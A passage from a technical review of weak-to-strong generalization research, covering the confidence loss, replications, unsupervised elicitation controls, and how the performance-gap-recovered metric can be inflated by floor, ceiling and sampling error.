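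Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own view:

L = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) is the student's probability for example *x*, f_w(x) is the weak label, and f̂_t(x) is the student's own prediction, set to 1 if f(x) is above a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. The formula amounts to ordinary training on a mixed target, (1 − α) × f_w(x) + α × f̂_t(x), where α sets how much the student's own prediction counts.

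In the example, the student's 0.8 rounds to 1. With α at 0.5, the target becomes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so training makes the student less confident in its correct answer but doesn't reverse it. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.825, and training makes the student slightly more confident. The same calculation can also reinforce the student's errors. If the student assigns a true statement a probability of 0.2 and the supervisor assigns it 0.7, an α of 0.75 produces a target of 0.175. The method can only help if the student is usually right when it and the supervisor disagree.

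α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, so the student learns what the task is before it starts trusting itself. Its final value was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The threshold moves so that exactly half of each batch rounds to 1, which prevents the student from drifting towards one answer for everything. This gives the method something that naive training lacks, namely the knowledge that about half the statements are true. Burns and colleagues found that this balancing usually made little difference but helped a lot in a few settings.

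With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The gain may be smaller for pairs closer in size, because according to the paper's introduction, naive fine-tuning typically recovers about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervises GPT-4.

The confidence loss did slightly worse than naive training for smaller students. It also didn't help, or made results worse, on some datasets where the supervisor and student were close in size, and on some where larger models did worse even with true labels. This fits the arithmetic above, since there is less reason to favor a student's predictions over its supervisor's labels when the student is not much better than the supervisor.

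Many other ideas failed to beat the naive control in preliminary tests, including stronger regularisation (penalties that discourage large changes to the model), a loss designed for noisy labels, averaging the model's weights over training, and rephrasing the questions. Training only on the supervisor's most confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping at 70% to 80%. Burns and colleagues warned that they had not fully tuned these alternatives. Incomplete tuning can disadvantage the new method in such a comparison, as well as the control.

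### When to stop training

If the student had unlimited training data and fitted the weak labels perfectly, it would give the supervisor's answer to every question, so it would have the supervisor's accuracy and a PGR of zero. Naive fine-tuning can therefore score above zero only if the student does not fully learn to imitate the supervisor. The amount of data, the number of epochs, the learning rate and the stopping rule all affect how closely the student imitates it.

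Burns and colleagues found that the student overfit to its supervisor's errors. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose and then began to drop well before the end of the first epoch. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it was learning patterns in the supervisor's errors rather than memorising individual labels.

On language tasks, stopping training when the student's accuracy against the true answers peaked gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping according to held-out weak labels. On reward modelling, the gain was about 5 points. The naive method can therefore produce three different scores on language tasks, depending only on when training stops.

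Stopping by ground truth isn't a legitimate method, as Burns and colleagues say, because it uses answers that the supervisor is supposed to lack. An experimenter who had those answers could train on them instead. The result also slightly overstates the benefit, because the highest of many noisy test scores is partly due to luck.

Ideal stopping is still useful for interpreting the confidence loss. At large gaps, it raised PGR by about 15 points over stopping by weak labels for naive training, but by only about 5 points for the confidence loss. If both methods could stop at the best moment, the confidence loss's lead would shrink by about 10 points. At the widest gap, it would still keep most of its 55-point lead, so better stopping alone probably can't replace the confidence loss.

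Whether a student outperforms its weak supervisor can depend on the amount of training data. In *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a network was trained on a weak model's labels using 75, 2,000 or 20,000 examples. With 75, it fitted the labels perfectly but did no better than its supervisor on the test. With 2,000, it eventually beat the supervisor. With 20,000, it improved early and then got worse as training continued. An experimenter who used only the smallest set would conclude that naive training doesn't work, and one who used only the largest would get a result that depended on when training stopped. The networks were very small, so these sample sizes don't carry over to language models.

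### How much the students imitated

Burns and colleagues also measured how often student and supervisor gave the same answer. For naive students, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's own accuracy, which is possible only if the student shares some of the supervisor's mistakes. If a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 85%, they must make the same mistake on at least 15% of them. The confidence loss lowered agreement, mainly on questions that the supervisor got wrong.

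Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues warn that naive training may look better in these experiments than it would with human supervisors. Pretraining on huge amounts of human writing gives a model plenty of practice at predicting what people would say, including their errors, but none at predicting the errors of a small language model.

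"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" gives a second reason for caution: the student may have seen similar questions with human answers during pretraining. The paper tests this with image models pretrained on unlabeled images. AlexNet, an older image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, supplied the weak labels. The better of two students reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 41.5%. Naive training can therefore bring out abilities that the student never saw demonstrated, at least in image recognition.

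### EleutherAI's replication

EleutherAI, a research group that works on openly available models, repeated the language experiments with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. It used the same 22 datasets plus a few others, then excluded four on which every model was almost perfect, leaving 21. It trained the models for three epochs with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters, and used weak labels to decide when to stop. EleutherAI scored the models by ROC AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one.

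In EleutherAI's experiments, the student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets. The "vanilla" training in EleutherAI's post differs slightly from the naive fine-tuning that Burns and colleagues ran, because it included the confidence term by default, with α at 0.5. But EleutherAI also trained students with plain cross-entropy and found no loss that was convincingly better, so the basic result doesn't seem to depend on the confidence term.

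The confidence loss did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets. If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more wins would happen only about 1.3% of the time. One-sided tests for an improvement gave surprisingly weak results by comparison. A paired *t*-test, which compares average scores, gave p = 0.135, and a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences, gave p = 0.079. The results are probably weak because the confidence loss did much worse on some of the other five datasets. It may therefore help on most datasets and still be a poor choice for a new one, if its rare failures are serious and there is no ground truth to reveal them.

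None of the group's other ideas improved results consistently:

- The student relabelled its own training data, and a fresh copy learned from the new labels. The researchers did this twice.
- One modified loss penalised uncertainty without rounding the student's predictions. Another trained only on examples about which the student was still unsure.
- Simple classifiers read the strong model's internal activations. The researchers tried using their predictions directly, as new training labels, and as a way to find and drop suspicious weak labels.

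EleutherAI concluded that the ordinary method might already bring out nearly all of the student's knowledge of these tasks, but warned that its negative results might not apply to larger models. It estimated where its two models would fall on the graphs that Burns and colleagues had published, and found that the confidence loss had also made little difference in that range of the graphs. The replication therefore neither contradicts nor confirms the large gain at the widest gap.

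Some evidence also suggests that a naive student's internal activations contain information missing from its answers. Burns and colleagues used true labels to train a simple linear classifier on the activations of naively fine-tuned students. It averaged 78% on a subset of the language tasks, clearly better than the students' own answers. The same kind of classifier scored 72% on the model before fine-tuning, and full fine-tuning on true labels scored 82%. The classifier isn't a usable method because it needs the true labels.

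Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) show in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, under assumptions common in this area, training on weak labels leaves an error that never disappears, even if the labels are refined first. An ideal procedure would do better, although it might take too much computation to run. Their result doesn't establish how large the remaining error is for any particular pair of language models.

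### Extra labels for the new method

Later papers usually include naive fine-tuning in their results tables and report how far a new method beats it. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) argue that a strong model shouldn't use weak labels for questions it can already answer. They train a classifier to predict whether the model knows the answer to a question. If it probably does, the model learns from its own answer. Otherwise, it learns from the weak label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

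In one set of experiments, the supervisor had 1.8 billion parameters and the student 14 billion. The table gives PGR on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about articles (BoolQ) and everyday reasoning about short texts (CosmosQA).

| | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | 44.8% | 17.6% | 21.2% |
| Confidence loss | 59.4% | 32.9% | 20.9% |
| Weak labels plus the extra classifier training | 64.4% | 33.1% | 29.7% |
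| Selective method | 70.8% | 40.7% | 44.6% |

The selective method beats naive fine-tuning by an average of 24 points. But its classifier learns from true answers to ARC, another set of science questions, which the naive student never sees. In the third row, the student gets the same classifier training but doesn't use the classifier to choose labels. The training alone raises PGR by an average of about 15 points. Against this better-matched control, the selective method's gain is about 10 points. Lang and colleagues report this comparison, but as a test of the method's components and not as the main baseline.

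The naive row may also be weaker than it needed to be. Lang and colleagues used OpenAI's released code with its default settings of two epochs and no early stopping. Burns and colleagues warn in that code that the learning rates are "not particularly tuned" and that the settings differ from those in their paper. Each of the five alternative losses that Lang and colleagues tested beat naive fine-tuning on SciQ and BoolQ with this supervisor. All five may be real improvements, since several let the student depart from the weak labels, but the original settings are also a plausible explanation when almost any change helps.

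Default settings can hurt the alternatives too. When GPT-2 supervised a much larger student, the confidence loss had a PGR of −10.8% on BoolQ, meaning the student did worse than its supervisor, while naive fine-tuning reached 3.9%. Burns and colleagues had found the confidence loss most useful when the gap between models was wide, as it was here.

### Better answers before any filtering

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report a larger gain over naive training in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, which used Llama 3 8B to supervise Llama 3 70B on school maths problems. Naive fine-tuning had a PGR of 7.2% and an accuracy of 75.2%. Their best result had a PGR of 120.5%, above the ceiling, and an accuracy of 81.5%. These figures imply a gap of only about 5.6 points between floor and ceiling.

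Their method has two stages. First, the weak model answers each question ten times. The researchers take its most common answer and keep the question only if enough of the ten attempts agree. They then train the strong model on the questions they kept, using those answers as labels. In the second stage, the trained strong model answers the questions that the weak model answered inconsistently. The researchers again keep only the consistent answers, then train the original strong model on the data from both stages.

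Shi and colleagues searched for the best agreement threshold, which they acknowledge varied a lot between tasks. They did no comparable search for the naive control, which used one learning rate and two epochs on both of the paper's maths datasets. This unequal tuning can't account for most of the gain, because first-stage accuracy ranged only from 79.0% to 80.3% across the four thresholds they report for this model, and even the lowest was nearly four points above naive training.

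The difference in labels is more important. As Shi and colleagues describe it, the conventional method trains directly on the weak model's answers, while theirs starts from the majority answer among ten. Majority voting usually improves maths answers, as the GSM8K results in the compute-matched comparisons showed. A control that trained on all the majority answers, without filtering, would separate the benefit of voting from the benefit of choosing questions. Shi and colleagues present their method as a cure for overfitting, so another obvious comparison would be naive training for one epoch or with early stopping.

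### Tuning without the answers

The naive control is hard to tune more carefully. Researchers usually try many settings and keep the one that scores best on held-out labels. Here those labels come from the weak supervisor, so this procedure favours the student that best imitates the supervisor, and a perfect imitator has a PGR of zero. Tuning on true labels for the same task would have the same problem as ground-truth early stopping.

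A reasonable compromise is to tune on other tasks whose answers are known and then keep the settings fixed. Burns and colleagues did nearly this in their language experiments, tuning their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets and keeping GPT-4 and the remaining datasets for the final test. For a fair comparison, the naive control should get as many tuning trials as the new method, including trials with different numbers of epochs. For *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods as baselines, including plain training on weak labels.

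## The strong model without the weak supervisor

A student can outperform its weak supervisor without having learned anything from it. In the example that introduced PGR, the student scored 70% and recovered half the gap. If the same strong model had scored 72% when simply asked the questions before training, training on the weak labels would have lowered its score by two points. PGR doesn't show this drop because the formula leaves out the strong model's score before training.

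Four controls test what the strong model can do without the supervisor.

| Control | Labels it uses | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | None | The model could already do the task when asked |
| Few-shot prompting | A handful of correct ones | The model only needed a few examples |
| Unsupervised elicitation | Labels the model writes itself | The model could have supervised itself |
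| Training on a few correct labels | All the correct labels available | The correct labels would have been more useful to the student than to its supervisor |

### Asking the model directly

A zero-shot prompt contains the question and perhaps some instructions. A few-shot prompt adds several example questions with answers. Neither changes the model.

Burns and colleagues tried both kinds of prompting on seven of their language tasks, and first compared them with fine-tuning using only correct labels. Both did badly at most model sizes, but their accuracy rose steeply for larger models. For the largest, prompting with five examples rivalled fine-tuning on many of the tasks. Five answers can't teach a model much about science or ethics, so these models must already have had most of the knowledge that the tasks tested.

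Accuracy was lower when the five answers came from the weak supervisor instead. The examples therefore did more than show the model the answer format, since wrong answers would have shown it equally well.

Prompting with five weak labels did worse than naive fine-tuning on the full set for small students, but matched or beat it for the largest ones. For students that large, a new method that beats naive fine-tuning may still not beat a short prompt. Students trained with the confidence loss generally did better than students prompted with weak labels.

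### Answers in the pretraining data

One objection to these results is that the strong model's training data already contained the answers. People discuss school science, ethics and everyday reasoning all over the internet, often as questions and answers. If a five-example prompt closes most of the gap between supervisor and ceiling, the model hardly needs fine-tuning, and the supervisor is only eliciting what the model learned from human text.

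Burns and colleagues would agree with part of this, since they see the supervisor's job as drawing out what the strong model already knows. They worry that their experiments make that job too easy, a problem they call pretraining leakage. They think the GPT-4 models very likely saw simple science questions like those in the SciQ dataset, in some form, during pretraining. A future model might learn superhuman skills through reinforcement learning without ever reading examples of them, and those skills could be harder to draw out.

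Burns and colleagues also suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompts may work best on tasks that look like text to which the model assigns high probability. If so, the prompting control would be unusually strong on today's benchmarks, and fine-tuning could compare better on skills nobody has written about. They did not test this. Their AlexNet experiment, described in the previous section, shows that weak-to-strong training can work without leakage, but it does not measure how much leakage contributed to the language results.

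### Students that got worse

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, use the strong model without weak supervision as a baseline. They argue that weak-to-strong generalisation occurs only if the student beats this baseline, and criticise Burns and colleagues for comparing the student with its supervisor instead. Their criticism of the main results is fair, but they overlook the prompting comparison on seven tasks.

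In one set of maths experiments, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini trained on solutions written by small models such as Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Naive fine-tuning did not improve GPT-3.5-Turbo on either of the two datasets, whichever of the three small models supervised it. Training on the small models' solutions often made the strong model substantially worse.

Somerstep and colleagues instead propose showing the strong model some weakly labelled examples in a prompt and having it write new answers to the remaining questions. The strong model then trains on its own answers. This refinement raised GPT-3.5-Turbo above its starting performance. With GPT-4o-mini, it beat naive fine-tuning but improved only slightly on the untouched model, so a paper that reported only the comparison with naive fine-tuning could have overstated the benefit.

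A simplified mathematical model suggests why naive training can do harm. In it, training on the weak labels produces a student somewhere between the original model and the supervisor. If the supervisor is much worse at the task, the student ends up worse than the original model.

In another of their experiments, the supervisor had something useful to teach. The weak models answered questions in the voice of a pirate, often getting the facts wrong. Falcon 7B, for example, named John Wayne as the star of a film that starred Paul Newman. The student was supposed to learn the voice without the mistakes. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10, and the table shows GPT-4o-mini's average score on TruthfulQA questions across four weak supervisors.

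| How GPT-4o-mini was trained | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping, with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the intermediate model | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Weak answers mixed with the strong model's own | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Refined answers | 7.3 | 7.3 |

The second row substitutes for the confidence loss, which the researchers couldn't use because they had no access to the models' weights. The untouched model was not told to talk like a pirate, so it is a poor control for style, but it is the right control for content. A single combined score would hide that bootstrapping taught the model the style but made its answers less accurate.

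These results don't imply that the students in the 2023 experiments also got worse. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini were chat assistants that OpenAI had already trained extensively to answer questions well. Burns and colleagues used base models, which are much worse at answering a plain question, so the untouched model was an easier control to beat. Their students also learned from a probability or a chess move, whereas a student trained on whole maths solutions can also pick up the supervisor's faulty reasoning.

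### Labels the model finds consistent

A base model's poor answer to a direct question doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had base models label their own training data, using a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM). It searches for the set of labels D with the highest score

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

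P(D) measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gives to each label when the other labelled examples are in the prompt. I(D) counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one maths problem as correct. α sets the balance between the two terms.

If a set of labels marks correct sums as true and incorrect ones as false, a model that can do arithmetic can predict any hidden label from the rest, which it can't do if the labels are random. Labels that mark every sum as true would also be easy to predict, so the method needs the penalty for contradictions.

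The search works as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the existing ones.
3. Fix any contradictions this creates. Keep the change if the score goes up, and occasionally even if it goes down, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
4. Repeat until the dataset has labels, revisiting earlier ones along the way, then train the model on the result.

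Wen and colleagues tested this on judging maths solutions with Llama 3.1 8B, and on two other tasks with Llama 3.1 70B.

| Task | Zero-shot prompt | Trained on ICM labels | Trained on people's or benchmark labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which chatbot reply is better? | 50% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

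The last column uses correct labels for the first two tasks and one person's opinion per pair for the third. The zero-shot scores are close to guessing, even though the prompt was highly optimised. A weakly supervised student that scored 70% on the maths task would be 22 points above one label-free control and 7 points below the other.

On another task, the supervisors were people who really were weaker than the model. They had to say which of two blog posts a man had written, and were right about 60% of the time. Llama trained on ICM labels scored 79.7%, almost the same as with correct labels (80.5%). Prompting the model with the human labels worked significantly worse, so the model did better on this task without the weak supervisors.

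The kind of mistake in the labels also matters. Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels that was as accurate as the ICM labels but had randomly placed errors, and models did substantially worse with it. They suspect that the ICM labels, even when wrong, fit the model's own understanding of the task better.

Pretraining leakage could help this method as well. Wen and colleagues can't inspect Llama's training data, but they worry less about leakage because zero-shot scores were near chance and they had changed the format of two of the benchmarks. The first argument is weak. ICM raised the same models' scores from near chance to 77% and 91%, so a low zero-shot score is evidently poor evidence of what a model has stored.

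Their experiment with a Claude 4 Sonnet base model is better evidence, because the model's pretraining data did not include the comparisons used. The model labelled 5,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained it on these labelled pairs as a reward model, then used it to train an assistant. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with production-quality human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding.

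*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theory of when such methods work. It treats the pretrained model as a prior, a set of initial expectations about which answers belong together, and proves that self-improvement succeeds if this prior approximates the process that produced the data well. On this account, ICM still depends on people, because its prior comes from pretraining on text they wrote.

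Wen and colleagues also built a task on which ICM was bound to fail. The model had to pick the better of two poems, and the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to guess this preference, and its accuracy was no better than chance. Even an unreliable supervisor could help here, because its labels would contain information that the strong model doesn't have.

### When truth isn't the obvious pattern

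*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al., 2026) compares ICM with simpler methods to find out which parts of ICM matter. In one of these methods, bootstrapped few-shot prompting, the model labels the data, then relabels it over several rounds, using its earlier answers as examples. These labels were about as accurate as ICM's and took much less compute to produce, so the elaborate search may not be what makes ICM work.

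Some of the same researchers then questioned whether the usual benchmarks are too easy for these methods. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, point out that truth is usually the most conspicuous pattern in such data, that about half of the examples are true, and that every question has a definite answer. They built datasets without these advantages:

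- In one, the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.
- In another, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were factually correct. With almost every method, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.
- A third mixed maths problems with opinions about politics. Every method was roughly as confident about the opinions as about the maths.

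Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapped prompting and simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations. They did not test ICM or any other method that fine-tunes the model, so ICM's results might hold up better. Still, their findings make unsupervised elicitation a less reliable control. It may match a weakly supervised student on a clean benchmark only because the data has no other prominent pattern that it could pick up instead of the truth. On messier data, inaccurate labels could still be useful if they point the model towards the right pattern. We can't tell from these experiments how often that happens, because they didn't include weak-to-strong training.

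### Correct labels for easier questions

People can often label easy questions correctly even when they can't label hard ones. In 2024, Peter Hase and colleagues reported in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that language models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. If so, a weak supervisor that labels hard questions badly might be more useful labelling easy ones.

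In an extreme version, Canavan and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B, using only statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 87% of the time. None of the unsupervised methods exceeded 75% when at least 99% of their training examples were safe, as may well be the case in practice. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, however, the classifier scored only 67%. Distractions in the other datasets also hurt its performance, so easy labels are not a reliable substitute for labels on the real task.

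### Giving the correct labels to the student

Researchers could also skip the weak supervisor and train the strong model on the correct labels used to train the supervisor. In the newer version of the code that Burns and colleagues released, the ceiling is exactly this model. Any PGR below 1 then means that the strong model would have performed better if it had learned from those labels directly.

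The experiment still has a purpose, since the supervisor stands in for a person who has no correct labels for the hardest tasks. But for a developer who has some of those labels, the direct comparison is the relevant one.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, call the result of that comparison the outperforming ratio (OPR):

OPR = error of the strong model trained on the few correct labels / error of the weak-to-strong student

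Error is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and the true values. An OPR above 1 means the student is more accurate than the strong model trained directly. If it is below 1, training the strong model directly is more accurate and takes fewer resources. Because OPR is a ratio of errors, it can make a small difference look large when both models are accurate. For example, errors of 2% and 1% give an OPR of 2.

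Dong and colleagues derive formulas for a simplified case in which the labels called correct contain some random noise. They also assume that fine-tuning relies on a limited number of features in each model. Let *n* be the number of correct labels, *N* the number of weak labels, *s* the number of features the strong model uses, *w* the number the weak one uses, and *o* the overlap between them. If both models can represent the task perfectly, their errors, in units of the noise variance, are

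student: [o + (s/N) × (w − o)] / (n − w − 1)

strong model on the correct labels: s / (n − s − 1)

This example uses 401 correct labels, 10,000 weak labels, 100 strong features and 200 weak features. The strong model trained on the correct labels has an error of 100/300 = 0.333. With an overlap of 90, the student's error is (90 + 0.01 × 110)/200 = 0.456. The other figures are calculated the same way.

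| | Overlap of 10 | Overlap of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the weak supervisor | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Error of the student | 0.060 | 0.456 |
| Error of the strong model on 401 correct labels | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Error of the ceiling model, trained on all 10,401 correct labels | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| PGR | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| OPR | 5.6 | 0.73 |

In the right-hand column, the student does worse than the same model trained on 401 correct labels, even though it halves its supervisor's error and recovers 55% of the gap. Those two results would look like a success in most papers.

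The overlap matters because it determines which of the supervisor's mistakes the student can copy. Dong and colleagues give the example of identifying a car's make. If the supervisor uses the shape of the body and the student uses the logo, the supervisor's mistakes are unrelated to the logo, so they act like random noise and average out over many examples. If both use the shape of the body, the student learns the supervisor's mistakes.

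In experiments on estimating people's ages from photographs, OPR fell as the number of correct labels grew, and rose when the researchers added noise to those labels. Adding weak labels generally helped, but with diminishing returns. An experimenter can therefore get a flattering OPR by starting with few correct labels or noisy ones, just as leaving out the comparison can produce a flattering PGR.

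OPR also leaves out the cost of the weak labels. Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose included it in their 2024 study *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, which used language tasks from Burns and colleagues. If a correct label costs $10 and a weak one $1, a $1,000 budget buys 100 correct labels, 1,000 weak ones or a mixture. They found that buying many weak labels worked best in some conditions and buying a few good ones worked best in others. In intermediate conditions, a mixture beat either alone. Adding a few-shot prompt to fine-tuning raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points for the same labelling budget.

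Wen and colleagues found that the number of labels mattered similarly when the model generated its own. A Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 labels from Claude 4 Sonnet itself beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6% on average, but lost to one trained on 5,000 human labels.

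## How the floor and ceiling set the performance-gap-recovered score

Weak-to-strong papers usually report their results as performance gap recovered (PGR). Researchers can raise a student's PGR without improving the student, for example by training the ceiling model badly. Random variation can also raise it when the gap between the floor and the ceiling is small.

### What a one-point change does

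PGR is (s − w) / (c − w), where *s* is the student's score, *w* is the floor and *c* is the ceiling. Its partial derivatives give the approximate effect of a one-point rise in each.

| One-point rise in | Change in PGR | If w = 60, s = 70 and c = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 1 / (c − w) | +0.05 |
| Floor | −(1 − PGR) / (c − w) | −0.025 |
| Ceiling | −PGR / (c − w) | −0.025 |

The effect of larger changes has to be calculated with the full formula. In the example, the supervisor scores 60, the student scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, so PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. If the student's score stays at 70, PGR falls to 10/25, or 0.4, when better training raises the ceiling to 85, and rises to 20/30, or 0.67, when the supervisor scores 50 instead of 60.

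The table also shows that whether the floor or the ceiling needs more scrutiny depends on PGR. When PGR is near 0, an error in the ceiling hardly matters, and an error in the floor counts almost as much as one in the student's score. When PGR is near 1, the floor and ceiling switch roles. The 0.97 reported for the *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* therefore depends heavily on how well the researchers trained the ceiling model.

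In practice, a worse supervisor also produces worse labels, so the student's score usually drops too. With the floor at 50 and the ceiling at 80, the student could fall from 70 to 65 and PGR would still be 0.5. If the student fell further, PGR would drop. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used the image classifier AlexNet to supervise a stronger one on distorted photographs. For one kind of distortion, AlexNet scored 40.2% as originally trained and 38.0% after the researchers replaced and retrained its final layer. The student's score fell by almost five points with the worse supervisor, and PGR fell from 20% to −1%. If the student's score had stayed the same, PGR would have risen to about 31%.

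### Sampling error

All three scores come from a limited number of test questions. If their errors are independent, with standard errors σ_s, σ_w and σ_c, the standard error of PGR is approximately

SE = √(σ_s² + (1 − PGR)² × σ_w² + PGR² × σ_c²) / (c − w)

For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions, σ is √(p(1 − p)/n). The next table uses 1,000 questions and a student halfway between floor and ceiling.

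| Floor, student, ceiling | Gap | PGR | Standard error of PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 70, 80 | 20 points | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| 65, 70, 75 | 10 points | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| 67.5, 70, 72.5 | 5 points | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 69, 70, 71 | 2 points | 0.5 | 0.89 |

The errors in the raw scores are nearly the same in every row, but dividing by a smaller gap produces a larger error in the performance-gap-recovered score. With a five-point gap, the experimenters would need about 12,600 questions to reduce that score's standard error to 0.1.

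These figures somewhat overstate the uncertainty, because experimenters normally give all three models the same questions. An unusually easy test raises all three scores, and PGR stays the same if they rise equally. If the three errors are of similar size and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 30% smaller. However, the formula covers only the choice of questions, and retraining a model with a different random seed also changes its score. The approximation is also unreliable when the gap is only two or three times its own standard error, since the true gap could then be close to zero. Researchers can account for the correlation, and see how often the gap is near zero, by randomly resampling the questions many times and recalculating PGR each time.

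Shi and colleagues tested the same models on 500 and then 5,000 questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. The student in the table below is a 67-billion-parameter DeepSeek model after the first stage of their method.

| | 500 questions | 5,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 11.4% | 9.34% |
| Student | 21.2% | 19.96% |
| Ceiling | 19.6% | 20.12% |
| PGR | 119.5% | 98.5% |
| Approximate standard error of PGR | 34 points | 7 points |

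PGR dropped by 21 points, though no raw score moved by much more than two. Shi and colleagues attributed the lower values to the weak model's lower score and concluded that the 500 questions were representative enough. But changing only the floor would have lowered PGR from 119.5% to 115.6%, so most of the drop came from changes in the student's score and the ceiling. Of the 13 versions of the student that they ran on both tests, seven beat the ceiling on the small test and three on the large one. The large test still supports their main claim, that the method recovers most of the gap, but it gives much less reason to think that the student outperforms a model trained on correct answers.

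Papers that report an error for PGR sometimes include only the error in the student's accuracy. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), one student's accuracy is 77.5% with a spread of 0.9 points, and its PGR is 42.1% with a spread of 4.2 points. The second spread is the first divided by the gap of about 21 points between floor and ceiling, which treats both as exactly known.

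### Negative and undefined values

PGR has no lower limit, and two equally bad values can have quite different causes. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, report these results for naive fine-tuning with Llama 3 8B as the student:

| Task and supervisor | Floor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgments, Llama 2 7B | 79.0% | 60.5% | 86.5% | −2.44 |
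| School maths, Mistral 7B | 11.6% | 9.2% | 12.6% | −2.43 |
| Everyday reasoning, Mistral 7B | 89.4% | 86.6% | 89.1% | None given |
| Moral judgments, Mistral 7B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 86.5% | None given |

In the top row, the student lost 18.5 points, which is a serious failure. In the second, it lost only 2.4 points, and PGR is just as low only because the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model was one point. The maths test has 1,319 questions, so that gap is about 13 answers, which is less than its standard error of roughly 1.3 points. If the ceiling model had got 17 fewer answers right, it would have scored below the supervisor, and the student's PGR would have been about +8.

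Guo and Yang left the other two cells blank because the supervisor beats the ceiling in both. That makes the denominator negative, so PGR rises as the student gets worse. The student in the bottom row, which lost 22.5 points, would get a PGR of about 7.8.

Leaving the cell blank is the right decision, but an average of the available PGRs then omits that 22.5-point loss, the largest in the comparison.

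The most extreme published values come from tiny gaps between the floor and ceiling. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on six sets of preferences between chatbot replies, using one pair of models from the Llama family and one from the Qwen family. This gave 12 settings in which the training and test questions came from the same dataset. In four of them, the gap was under one point, while the accuracies had standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.77 points across three training runs. In the smallest case, the floor was 87.97% and the ceiling 88.05% on 1,222 test pairs, a difference of one answer.

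One of the methods they tested gained 3.4 points in that setting and lost 14.7 in another, which gave PGRs of about 4,200% and −1,600%. The percentages make the gain look much larger than the loss, when it was less than a quarter of the size.

### Values above one

The ceiling is the score of one model, trained on one set of correct labels with one choice of settings. It isn't a mathematical maximum, so a student with the same architecture can in principle score higher. *EnsemW2S* (2025) reports a PGR above 100% with GPT-2 medium as the supervisor and GPT-2 large as the student, and describes outperforming the strong model as the "ambitious aim" of this research. The result would be remarkable if it held up, but a ceiling that is too low or chance on the test would produce the same figure.

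Shi and colleagues achieved a PGR of 120.5% on school maths with Llama 3, where the student beat the ceiling by 1.1 points. The standard error is about 1.5 points for that margin and about 31 points for the PGR. The result was also the best of 24 combinations of filtering thresholds, all scored on the test questions, while the ceiling came from a single attempt, so the high PGR is probably partly luck. A fair test would choose the thresholds on separate questions or give the ceiling model 24 attempts as well.

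### What the supervisor learned from

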